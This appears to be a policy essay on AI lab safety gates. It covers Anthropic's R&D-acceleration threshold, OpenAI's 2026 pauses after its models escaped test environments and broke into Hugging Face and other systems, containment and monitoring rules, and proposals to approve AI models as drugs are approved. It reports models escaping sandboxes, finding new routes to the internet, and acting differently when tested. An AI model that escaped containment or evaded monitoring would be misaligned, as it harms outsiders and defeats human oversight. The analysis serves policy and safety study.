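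| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because the gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth in one year.

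The July revision, version 3.4, addressed the case where AI tools only prevent a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. They have doubled the pace, since threefold annual growth takes two years to reach a factor of nine. This does not cross the threshold, because progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may simply continue. But in both the April and July revisions, Anthropic resolved an ambiguity in a way that makes the threshold harder to cross.

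METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the stock market filing, in which the company based its decision on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Anthropic had just assessed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as probably still below the threshold. Acting on a forecast makes a gate stronger because it leaves time to prepare.

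The episode supports Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid when the answer does not force it to stop. It also fits the critics' complaint that crossing the line did not by itself require a pause. Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

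Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the announcement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies must slow down. A pause in general release keeps a new model from the public, but it does not by itself stop the lab from training it or using it for research, and the dangers of automated research arise largely inside the lab. Anthropic's October roadmap includes a plan to address the pace of development itself, with a policy framework due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

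## OpenAI: the training pause of August 2026

OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, more than three months before Anthropic paused general releases. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI still had a written rule that could halt work on a model during development. The rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks its models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research).

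### One gate for release and another for development

A model reaches the High level if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI must protect the weights of a High model during development and have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against misbehaviour by the model itself before using it internally on a large scale.

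The Critical level is for models that create a new kind of danger. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. As in biology, reaching this level requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards, and to apply them during development whether or not it plans a release.

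The framework has detailed examples of safeguards for the High level but none for Critical. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it reached that level. The framework therefore defined what would trigger a pause, but there were no agreed conditions for ending one. A drug trial plan would have the same gap if it named the side effect that would stop the trial but not what the company must do before giving the drug again.

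Decisions begin with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets warning scores in advance. Experts can follow up with slower and more expensive tests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose members are appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

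OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

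The case for this clause is that refusing dangerous help to OpenAI's users prevents little harm if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. That reasoning applies to misuse but is much weaker for a model that acts harmfully by itself, because a rival's unsafe model does not make OpenAI's any safer. The clause also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards partway toward those of a careless competitor. The FDA does not relax its requirements for a drug company because a competitor sells an untested medicine. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August announcements.

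### What OpenAI stopped, and when

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, an unreleased model, was not involved. *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI announced Astra on 2 August together with ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

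Five days later, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that recent tests and expert assessments meant it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not yet meet new security rules and let the rest continue. The rules included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

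Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra was a Critical risk, but OpenAI's own wording was more tentative. OpenAI acted without being certain, as Anthropic had done when it activated ASL-3. This was consistent with the framework, which also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical.

On 18 August OpenAI described a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. Reports of "the pause" often describe several stoppages as one, though they had different conditions for restarting.

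| When | What OpenAI stopped | What it required before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | A review of each workload, and new controls |
| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | A move to environments that met them |
| Two weeks, reported on 18 August | RL training on the latest models intended for deployment | Stronger, attack-tested research environments and wider monitoring |
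| On hold as of 18 August | The largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller training runs and tests, proof that safeguards worked, and more evidence of alignment |
| September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Additional safeguards |

### The conditions for restarting and the cost

Some of the August conditions were specific enough for an engineer to check. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any workload that ran model-written code, and it added network controls meant to prevent a single breach from being enough to reach the internet. It also required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, so the work most useful for meeting the conditions resumed first.

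The condition for the largest run was much vaguer. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but it published no test, score or deadline that outsiders could use to judge when it had enough. Zhu's advice to drug researchers, to set the smallest effect that counts as positive before a study begins, would have helped here. Testing smaller runs first is a sensible way to gather inexpensive evidence, much as Lilly's Chorus unit did, but it can miss problems that appear only at full scale.

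OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping individual runs. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they should pause the activity. Stopping by default in unclear cases is safer when wrongly continuing could harm other organisations.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitored, with large differences between workloads. Inference is the computing used to run a model, as opposed to updating its weights. If a lab uses 100 units of computing, 50 of them for monitored inference, monitoring adds 10 units, or 10% of the total. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the overhead as a fifth of the machine, which is too high unless the lab monitors everything it runs.

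The delays probably cost more than the monitoring, but OpenAI put no figure on them, writing only that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its competitors did not pause. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, Axios reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would act alone until the industry agreed on common safety standards, according to 凤凰网. By the end of November OpenAI was proposing shared limits on capability, measured partly by how well a model predicts text. It said its earlier pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

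### The September guidelines

In September an internal research model exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The August work had evidently left at least one gap. This time, though, the company stopped a wide range of work after a brief lapse instead of waiting for a more serious one.

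On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It doubted that anyone could yet make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

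卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the proposed process. The documentation covers how the lab trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. A colleague then writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

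The veto is a large change from the 2025 framework, where the advisory group could only recommend. Suppose each of the three reviewers would veto 60% of the runs that should stop and 10% of the good ones. If they judge independently, 94% of the bad runs would get at least one veto, but so would 27% of the good ones. Reviewers who read the same document tend to make the same mistakes, so both figures would be lower in practice. False stops should do less harm than in drug development, because a training team can often fix the problem and apply again.

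Under the guidelines, the senior managers in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. The lab also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. Approval can therefore lapse after a run has started, much as a drug company with permission to start a trial must still watch for side effects and may have to stop.

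OpenAI presented these as early recommendations that it was still putting into practice. At about the same time, it dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* that OpenAI alleged such a breach. The dispute does not establish that the company punished disagreement, but a dissent report is useful only if its author feels free to criticise harshly.

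### The restart and the release of Astra

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. KSL's report refers to frontier models in general and does not mention the large run that OpenAI had put on hold in August. That run may have restarted the same day, restarted earlier and stopped again in September, or still been on hold. The report is therefore good evidence that frontier training resumed on that date, but not that OpenAI had met its August condition for the largest run.

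The evidence OpenAI made public was mainly about containment. OpenAI had barred internet access during frontier training and used its strongest models to attack the barriers around its research systems. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes what those models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Tests that find real weaknesses are more convincing than tests that every system passes, provided the lab fixes the weaknesses before relying on the barriers.

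METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said on 22 October that their outside testing had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Training had been running for three weeks by then. OpenAI may have known about some of these flaws and fixed them before 1 October, but the public learned of them only after the decision to restart.

Containment also limits the damage a model can do during training without showing whether the model is aligned. OpenAI's question in August was about alignment, meaning whether the model would try to do damage at all. The difference matters more at later stages, because the lab must eventually connect the model to real code and users to benefit from it.

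OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before broader internal deployment. The gate comes at the right point, as the model moves from an isolated research environment to one where it can affect the company's own work. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview served the same purpose.

On 18 November OpenAI set out three stages of safeguards, from training to release, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and protects against misuse and misbehaviour at scale during external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of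 an order.

The 35-second limit starts only when someone gives the order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm. So a model could keep running for about an hour before anyone had to stop it. The automatic stop is a bigger improvement than the 35-second limit because it removes the wait for a human decision in one of the most dangerous cases.

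By the end of November, a model from the Astra line, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available. The 2025 framework allowed OpenAI to release it in either of two ways, and the release alone does not show which one OpenAI used. OpenAI could conclude after further testing that the finished model was below the Critical level, and meet the High standard for release. The August alarm would then have been a precaution about an ability the model did not have. Or OpenAI could treat the model as Critical and judge that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It would then have released a model with an ability it considered a new kind of danger, relying entirely on those safeguards.

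### How well the gate worked

| Part of the gate | Set in the 2025 framework | Decided in August 2026 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A definition of Critical cyber ability | That failing to rule it out was enough to act |
| Consequence | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI had specified them | Which Astra work could continue, and the length of the RL pause |
| Safeguards for Critical | No detailed standard | Isolation, network limits and universal monitoring for Astra |
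| Evidence for restarting | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | More evidence of alignment for the largest run |
| Decision | The chief executive, on the advisory group's recommendation | A proposed veto for each senior reviewer of a training run |

OpenAI had defined the danger more than a year before finding signs of it in Astra, and it acted even though the model was valuable and the evidence was incomplete. This is an achievement for a written policy, and it weakens the view that a lab will always redefine a threshold when a promising model approaches it.

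OpenAI improvised the second half of the gate. It had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but on 18 August, 11 days after the Astra finding, it was still saying it would revise the document. It was therefore writing the standard for continuing while deciding which work met it. The staff may have done this carefully, but they knew which projects each version of the rules would delay. A company can avoid that pressure by settling the rules earlier.

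The incident also exposed a weakness that the Astra finding alone would not have revealed. The framework's routine tests centre on models OpenAI plans to deploy, although it also covers major internal agents and allows earlier checks. The models that broke into Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Brockman concedes in *The Defender's Window* that the company underestimated its models.

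This is a common way for a gate to fail. If a lab monitors only the models it considers dangerous and underestimates one, it won't run the monitoring that might reveal the mistake. A better rule would be to monitor any new model that can run code until tests show that less monitoring is safe. OpenAI moved towards this in August when it extended monitoring to all tool-using RL training and evaluation above a certain level.

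Months before the incident, two employees told OpenAI executives that security was inadequate and were told that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible to meet release dates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports before he resigned, argued in an essay that finding problems by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

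It is hard to tell how much OpenAI would have paused without the Hugging Face incident. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it, but in its own August account it gave both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for urgency. The framework can explain the restrictions on Astra, but it cannot fully explain a two-week stop to RL on all the latest models intended for deployment, since the rule on halting development applied only at the Critical level. That broader stop looks more like a response to the discovery that the research environments were unsafe.

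Neither of the August announcements names the person who ordered the pause. Under the framework, the authority lay with Altman or a delegate, who also had to weigh the consequences of falling behind. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's actions with its published rule, but they had no test scores to check the Astra finding. The framework lets OpenAI decide when a model needs outside testing. METR and Redwood examined the incident and probed the company's systems, which gave the public some independent evidence about security, but they had no power to prevent the restart. When the FDA puts a drug trial on hold, the company needs the agency's agreement to resume. OpenAI set its own conditions, decided when it had met them, and announced the restart three weeks later.

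## Proposals to approve AI models as drugs are approved

Some people would rather have a public agency make decisions like OpenAI's restart, as the United States does with drugs. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants an FDA-style approval system. Under such a system, the company that profits from passing a gate would no longer make the final decision on whether it had passed. How well this would work depends on how closely AI models resemble drugs.

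### What a developer would have to file

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan for such a system. A new US agency would oversee any model that its developer intends to train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No model had used that many when the plan came out. Development would have five phases, separated by gates.

| Phase | What the developer files | What the agency decides | Nearest step for a drug |
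|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The computing power it expects to use | Whether the project needs certification | Early talks with the FDA |
| Before training | Design, data, schedule, forecasts of the model's abilities, safety measures and data centre security | Whether training can start | Application to begin human trials |
| Training | Test results from unfinished versions, and a plan for the final tests | What the finished model must satisfy, and whether training can continue | Plans and results for each trial phase |
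| After training | Final test results, with an argument that they meet each requirement | Whether the developer can release the model, and on what terms | Application for approval |
| After release | Incident reports and repeat tests | Whether the certificate remains valid | Monitoring of side effects |

The plan only loosely resembles drug approval, because it borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. It also regulates an earlier stage of development. A drug company can make a new molecule in its laboratory without the FDA's permission, but an AI lab would need permission to train a large model. The main reason is that someone could steal a dangerous model by copying its weights.

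The agency can use the forecasts to notice surprises. Suppose a developer predicts that its half-trained model will complete 40% to 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 70%. The developer must then revise its forecast for the finished model. If the new forecast goes well beyond what the agency approved, the developer has to strengthen its safety and security measures, and the agency can pause the run. A developer could reduce the risk of a pause by overestimating the model's capabilities, but it would then pay for protection it does not need.

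While training continues, the agency writes the requirements for release and the developer plans how to test them. In aviation, such requirements can be very exact. For example, an airliner's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. *Certified Safe* offers no such list of requirements for AI. It says that two of the most serious obstacles to its plan are writing a complete list and then proving that a model meets every item.

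Developers might also cheat, as Volkswagen did when it fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. The AI agency would therefore repeat a sample of the developer's tests, perhaps without revealing which ones. It would have more trouble catching a lab that secretly used an uncertified model internally. This is a serious gap because Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered important safety problems through internal use.

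The computing threshold would also become less useful over time. A leading model from 2021 had 280 billion weights. By late 2023, a model one-fortieth of that size did better on a standard test of knowledge. A fixed threshold could eventually miss dangerous models that developers had learned to train with less computing power.

### Why drug regulators can use a veto

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a book on the FDA's regulation of drugs, has examined whether the agency's methods would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests before it takes a further step, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The definition excludes laws that only require tests or reports, and licences that a company can get without testing.

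The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would gather for itself, so the company tests more. The company also has a reason to behave well after one product is approved, because much of its future profit depends on getting the next one approved. That incentive could be strong for AI labs, which replace their best models within months.

But the veto works for drugs partly because the regulator can identify the product, its maker and the tests, and knows much of what might go wrong. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, so they can recognise a case, count how many patients it affects and estimate its likely consequences. Nobody has comparable statistics for an AI model that helps someone attack a power grid or that acts against its developer's wishes. Testers can search for such behaviour, but they tend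 to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial institutions' stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

In an earlier and more tentative essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) suggests that regulators should use war games and detailed fictional scenarios to find dangers that have not yet occurred. This could give testers more dangers to look for, but it would not show how likely each one is. Carpenter also warns against basing the rules on the worst imaginable scenario.

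Regulators also need enough staff and information to check what companies do. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI labs face far less scrutiny than banks. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish tests after approval. Five years after new drugs were approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further. An AI regulator should therefore be wary of letting a lab release a model on the promise that it will test it properly later.

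Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. Large training runs need so much computing power that data centre operators could help regulators detect them, and the high cost may keep the number of developers small. They also point out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the US government remove drugs from sale but not approve them beforehand. Companies did not have to show that new drugs were safe until 1938, the year after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. From 1962, they also had to prove that the drugs worked.

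AI regulators could likewise begin with registration and incident reports, and use what they learn to design better tests. The weakness, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that society might not recover from the most severe failures. Gradual learning suits harms that are small and frequent enough to count, but a regulator facing a possible catastrophe would have to act on much weaker evidence.

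### What a clinical trials doctor sees missing

In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, Max Schons, a physician who has worked on clinical trials, estimates that drug companies spend 50% to 90% of their research and development budgets on quality and safety, while AI companies spend only a few percent. He proposes that AI companies spend at least one dollar on such work for every ten they spend on training.

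These are one author's rough estimates, and the upper drug figure is generous. For a drug that costs $1 billion to bring to approval, Schons puts failed candidates at $330 million, clinical trials at $335 million, and laboratory and animal work at $225 million. The total reaches about 90% only if all of that counts as quality and safety work, although much of it goes on finding out whether drugs are effective. He does not count an AI lab's tests of whether its model is useful as quality and safety work. The AI figure may also be out of date, since OpenAI's monitoring alone added about a fifth to the inference computing it covered in August 2026. Drug companies probably spend a larger share on testing, but the gap is likely smaller than Schons suggests.

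Schons's point about scientific method does not depend on those estimates. Researchers running a drug trial decide in advance what they will measure and how many patients they need. In AI, a team of three to ten experts often tries to make a model do something dangerous, and the lab is reassured if they fail. Another team might have succeeded, so he wants many independent attempts and a statistical limit on how often people could succeed.

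Drug companies also depend on outsiders who have few equivalents at AI labs. Ethics committees review trials, independent boards watch for harm, physicians treat the patients, and contract research organisations often run the studies. Many of these people can lose their licences or face prosecution if they ignore bad practice. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's Risk Report was a step towards this kind of outside scrutiny, but Anthropic could have vetoed it.

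### A fixed molecule and a changing model

An approved drug stays the same molecule while it is on sale, but an AI model can change every few weeks. The lab may train it further, and customers may connect it to tools that make it more capable. If a review takes six weeks and the lab updates its model every two weeks, the approved version will be three updates old when the decision arrives.

It can be unclear what the regulator should approve. A certificate for a set of weights would cover both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, even though their risks differ greatly. It would make more sense for the regulator to certify the weights together with their safeguards, permitted users and tools, and to treat a change in any of these as a possible reason to retest.

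*Certified Safe* proposes that a developer who alters a model during the final review repeat a large, representative sample of tests. Retesting is more practical for AI than for drugs, because a lab can rerun many automated tests cheaply, while a drug company would need new patients. The regulator would still have to decide which changes matter. Carpenter notes that a broad definition of a new product would spread inspectors too thinly, while a narrow one would let risky products escape review. Retesting offers little protection once a lab has published a model's weights, since anyone can modify their own copy.

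Regulators approve drugs for stated uses, but people use the same AI model to write software, plan holidays and ask for medical advice. Schons argues that if a model is too general to test properly, the developer should narrow what people can use it for. *Certified Safe* proposes putting this into law by listing the permitted forms of deployment and banning all others.

The FDA is considering a version of this approach for medical devices that use generative AI. In a discussion paper, the agency sorts these devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A tool that gives patients information would face different requirements from one that can start a treatment order. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the basic idea.

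Reviewing a hospital tool this way is much easier than reviewing the general model behind it. Restricting a model's use does not remove an ability from its weights, so someone who steals the weights or gets around the filters could still exploit it. Drug approval also relies on people's judgment after a drug is approved. American doctors can legally prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, but they have professional training and can be sued, while most AI users have no comparable professional overseeing how they use a model.

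### Misuse, bystanders and dangerous tests

Drug trials are designed to find harm to patients who take a medicine more or less as directed, not to find out what a determined attacker could do with it. This difference affects how to interpret failure rates as well as which tests to run. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 will usually stay about that rare, but an attacker can search for the one prompt in 10,000 that gets past a model's safeguards, use it repeatedly and share it with others.

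AI labs therefore need security methods, such as paying outsiders to attack the safeguards and limiting who can use the riskiest models. Drug regulation is a partial model for limiting access. Society controls dangerous medicines through prescriptions and law enforcement as well as trials, and Anthropic's decision to give Mythos 5 only to vetted partners follows similar reasoning.

AI models can also harm people who don't use them. A patient with a fatal illness may reasonably accept a dangerous drug because the patient also stands to benefit, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model or agreed to any risk. Consent from customers would therefore not be enough, and a regulator would have to weigh the benefits to users against possible harm to everyone else. Ethics committees might help by giving bystanders a representative, but Schons acknowledges that the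 drug industry has little experience with harm to people outside its market.

Harm from AI can also cross borders easily, so strict approval in one country gives limited protection if developers can move elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell cite one encouraging precedent, in which European drug regulation was once weaker than American regulation but became stricter instead of lowering American standards.

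The analogy with drug approval is weakest for a system that reviews models only before release. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped during cybersecurity evaluations and entered other organisations' systems. These tests harmed outsiders, which drug trials rarely do.

The best reply is to require approval before the dangerous test, as a drug company needs the FDA's permission before first testing a drug in humans. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring approved safety measures before training and protected environments for risky experiments. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, some later modifications, or the data centres themselves. An inspector would need to check that the test environments are isolated, since both companies thought theirs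 were secure enough to use.

Unlike a drug, a model may also learn in training to behave well when it is being tested and differently afterwards. Studying the model's internal workings and testing it secretly may help, but a regulator cannot assume that good behaviour in a test will continue after release, even if the developer is honest.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The Act is closer to the American drug law of 1906 than to the modern FDA's rules, because the authorities can act against a product but do not have to approve it first.

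The escapes have led to the first test of enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Some argue that the Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing. If they are right, the EU's rules have a gap at the testing stage, when these models caused damage.

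No US federal law requires developers to evaluate a model's risks before release, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published on 4 December. The bill would require independent safety tests and ban the most dangerous systems. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, summarise their risk assessments for new models and report critical incidents, but the state does not approve models.

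China comes closer to requiring approval. Under rules from 2023, companies must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, companies wait to launch until the authorities accept the filing. The process focuses on the content a service might produce for the public, so it is a poor guide to how a regulator could assess catastrophic risk.

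*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that US senators have discussed. It would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of unsafe ones. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

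## How strong the evidence at a gate must be

No matter who runs the safety tests, a gate is only as good as their predictive validity, meaning how well their results predict what happens later. A company learns very little from a test with low predictive validity, even if the test is fast, cheap and perfectly repeatable.

### Better tests or more tests

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley tried to explain why drug research became less productive while its tools improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year.

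Their model gives every molecule two scores, one on an early test and one on the final outcome, such as regulatory approval. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them represents the test's predictive validity. At a correlation of 1, the test ranks the molecules perfectly, and at 0 it is no better than chance. The company keeps the molecules that score above a cut-off on the test, and the model calculates how many of those would also succeed on the final outcome.

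Suppose one molecule in 100 would make a good drug, and a company keeps only the best scorer out of every 10,000 it tests. If the correlation between test scores and the molecules' true quality is 0.5, about 34% of the molecules it keeps are good. Testing ten times as many and keeping the best in 100,000 raises that share to 46%. Improving the test so that the correlation rises to 0.6 raises it to 52%, without testing more molecules. Scannell and Bosley find the same pattern over much of the range they examined. They suspect that a tenfold gain in speed would impress everyone, but that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a 0.1 change in correlation as experimental noise.

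Several weaker tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another of their calculations, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With one test that has a 0.9 correlation with the final outcome, the company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With three tests in a row at 0.6, it screens 70 and still makes more mistakes. A second test can make decisions worse if it correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the final outcome. AI labs are at risk of this problem because they can run thousands of automated tests overnight, and many of those tests may measure nearly the same thing.

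The exact figures apply only where good candidates are rare, as in a library of untested molecules. Most projects that reach a safety gate at an AI lab are probably acceptable, so suppose instead that 100 projects arrive, 20 of them are unsafe, and every test wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones.

| Test at the gate | Unsafe projects that pass | Unsafe share of those that pass | Safe share of those stopped |
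|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of unsafe projects | 4 | 5% | 33% |
| Catches 50% of unsafe projects | 10 | 12% | 44% |
| Two independent tests, each catching 80% | 0.8 | 1% | 44% |

The first test cuts the share of unsafe projects from 20% to 5%, but a third of the projects it stops were safe. The weaker test lets through more than twice as many unsafe projects and stops just as many safe ones. A second test helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. If both tests miss the same four unsafe projects, the second only stops more safe projects.

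A lab doesn't normally know what share of unsafe projects its tests catch. It could get a rough estimate by deliberately training flawed models in an isolated environment and checking whether the testers notice the flaws. If they caught 16 of 20 planted flaws, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Real flaws may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

### Setting the bar before the trial

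Even a good test needs a rule, written before the trial begins, for turning its result into a decision. AstraZeneca's rule builds on *Model‐based Drug Development* (Lalonde, Kowalski and colleagues, 2007). Paul Frewer, a statistician at the company, and three co-authors published the rule in 2016, and *Decision Making in Early Clinical Development* (Frewer, 2018) explains how it works in practice.

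The team sets two numbers. The lower reference value is the smallest effect that would make the drug worth having, and the target value is the effect the team hopes for. Both need supporting evidence, such as the results of existing treatments. The trial can then end in one of three ways:

- **Go**, if the company can be 80% confident that the effect exceeds the minimum, and the target is still within reach.
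- **Stop**, if it can be 90% confident that the effect falls short of the target.
- **Consider**, if neither is true.

In one of Frewer's examples, the minimum response rate is 10% and the target is 25%. With 20 patients, four or more responders mean go, three mean consider, and two or fewer mean stop. A drug with a true response rate of 25% gets a go 77% of the time and a stop 9% of the time. A drug with a true response rate of 10% gets a go 13% of the time.

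Teams could easily treat "consider" as "go". AstraZeneca limits this by letting them name a second measurement in advance, which decides the outcome if the main result is unclear. This is one way to protect a drug like olaparib, which worked in a subgroup that researchers already had reason to single out. Teams can also compare the drug with others in the portfolio, and drop it if money is short and better candidates are available. If a planned trial has a 30% or greater chance of ending in "consider", the company regards the design as unacceptable and enlarges the trial.

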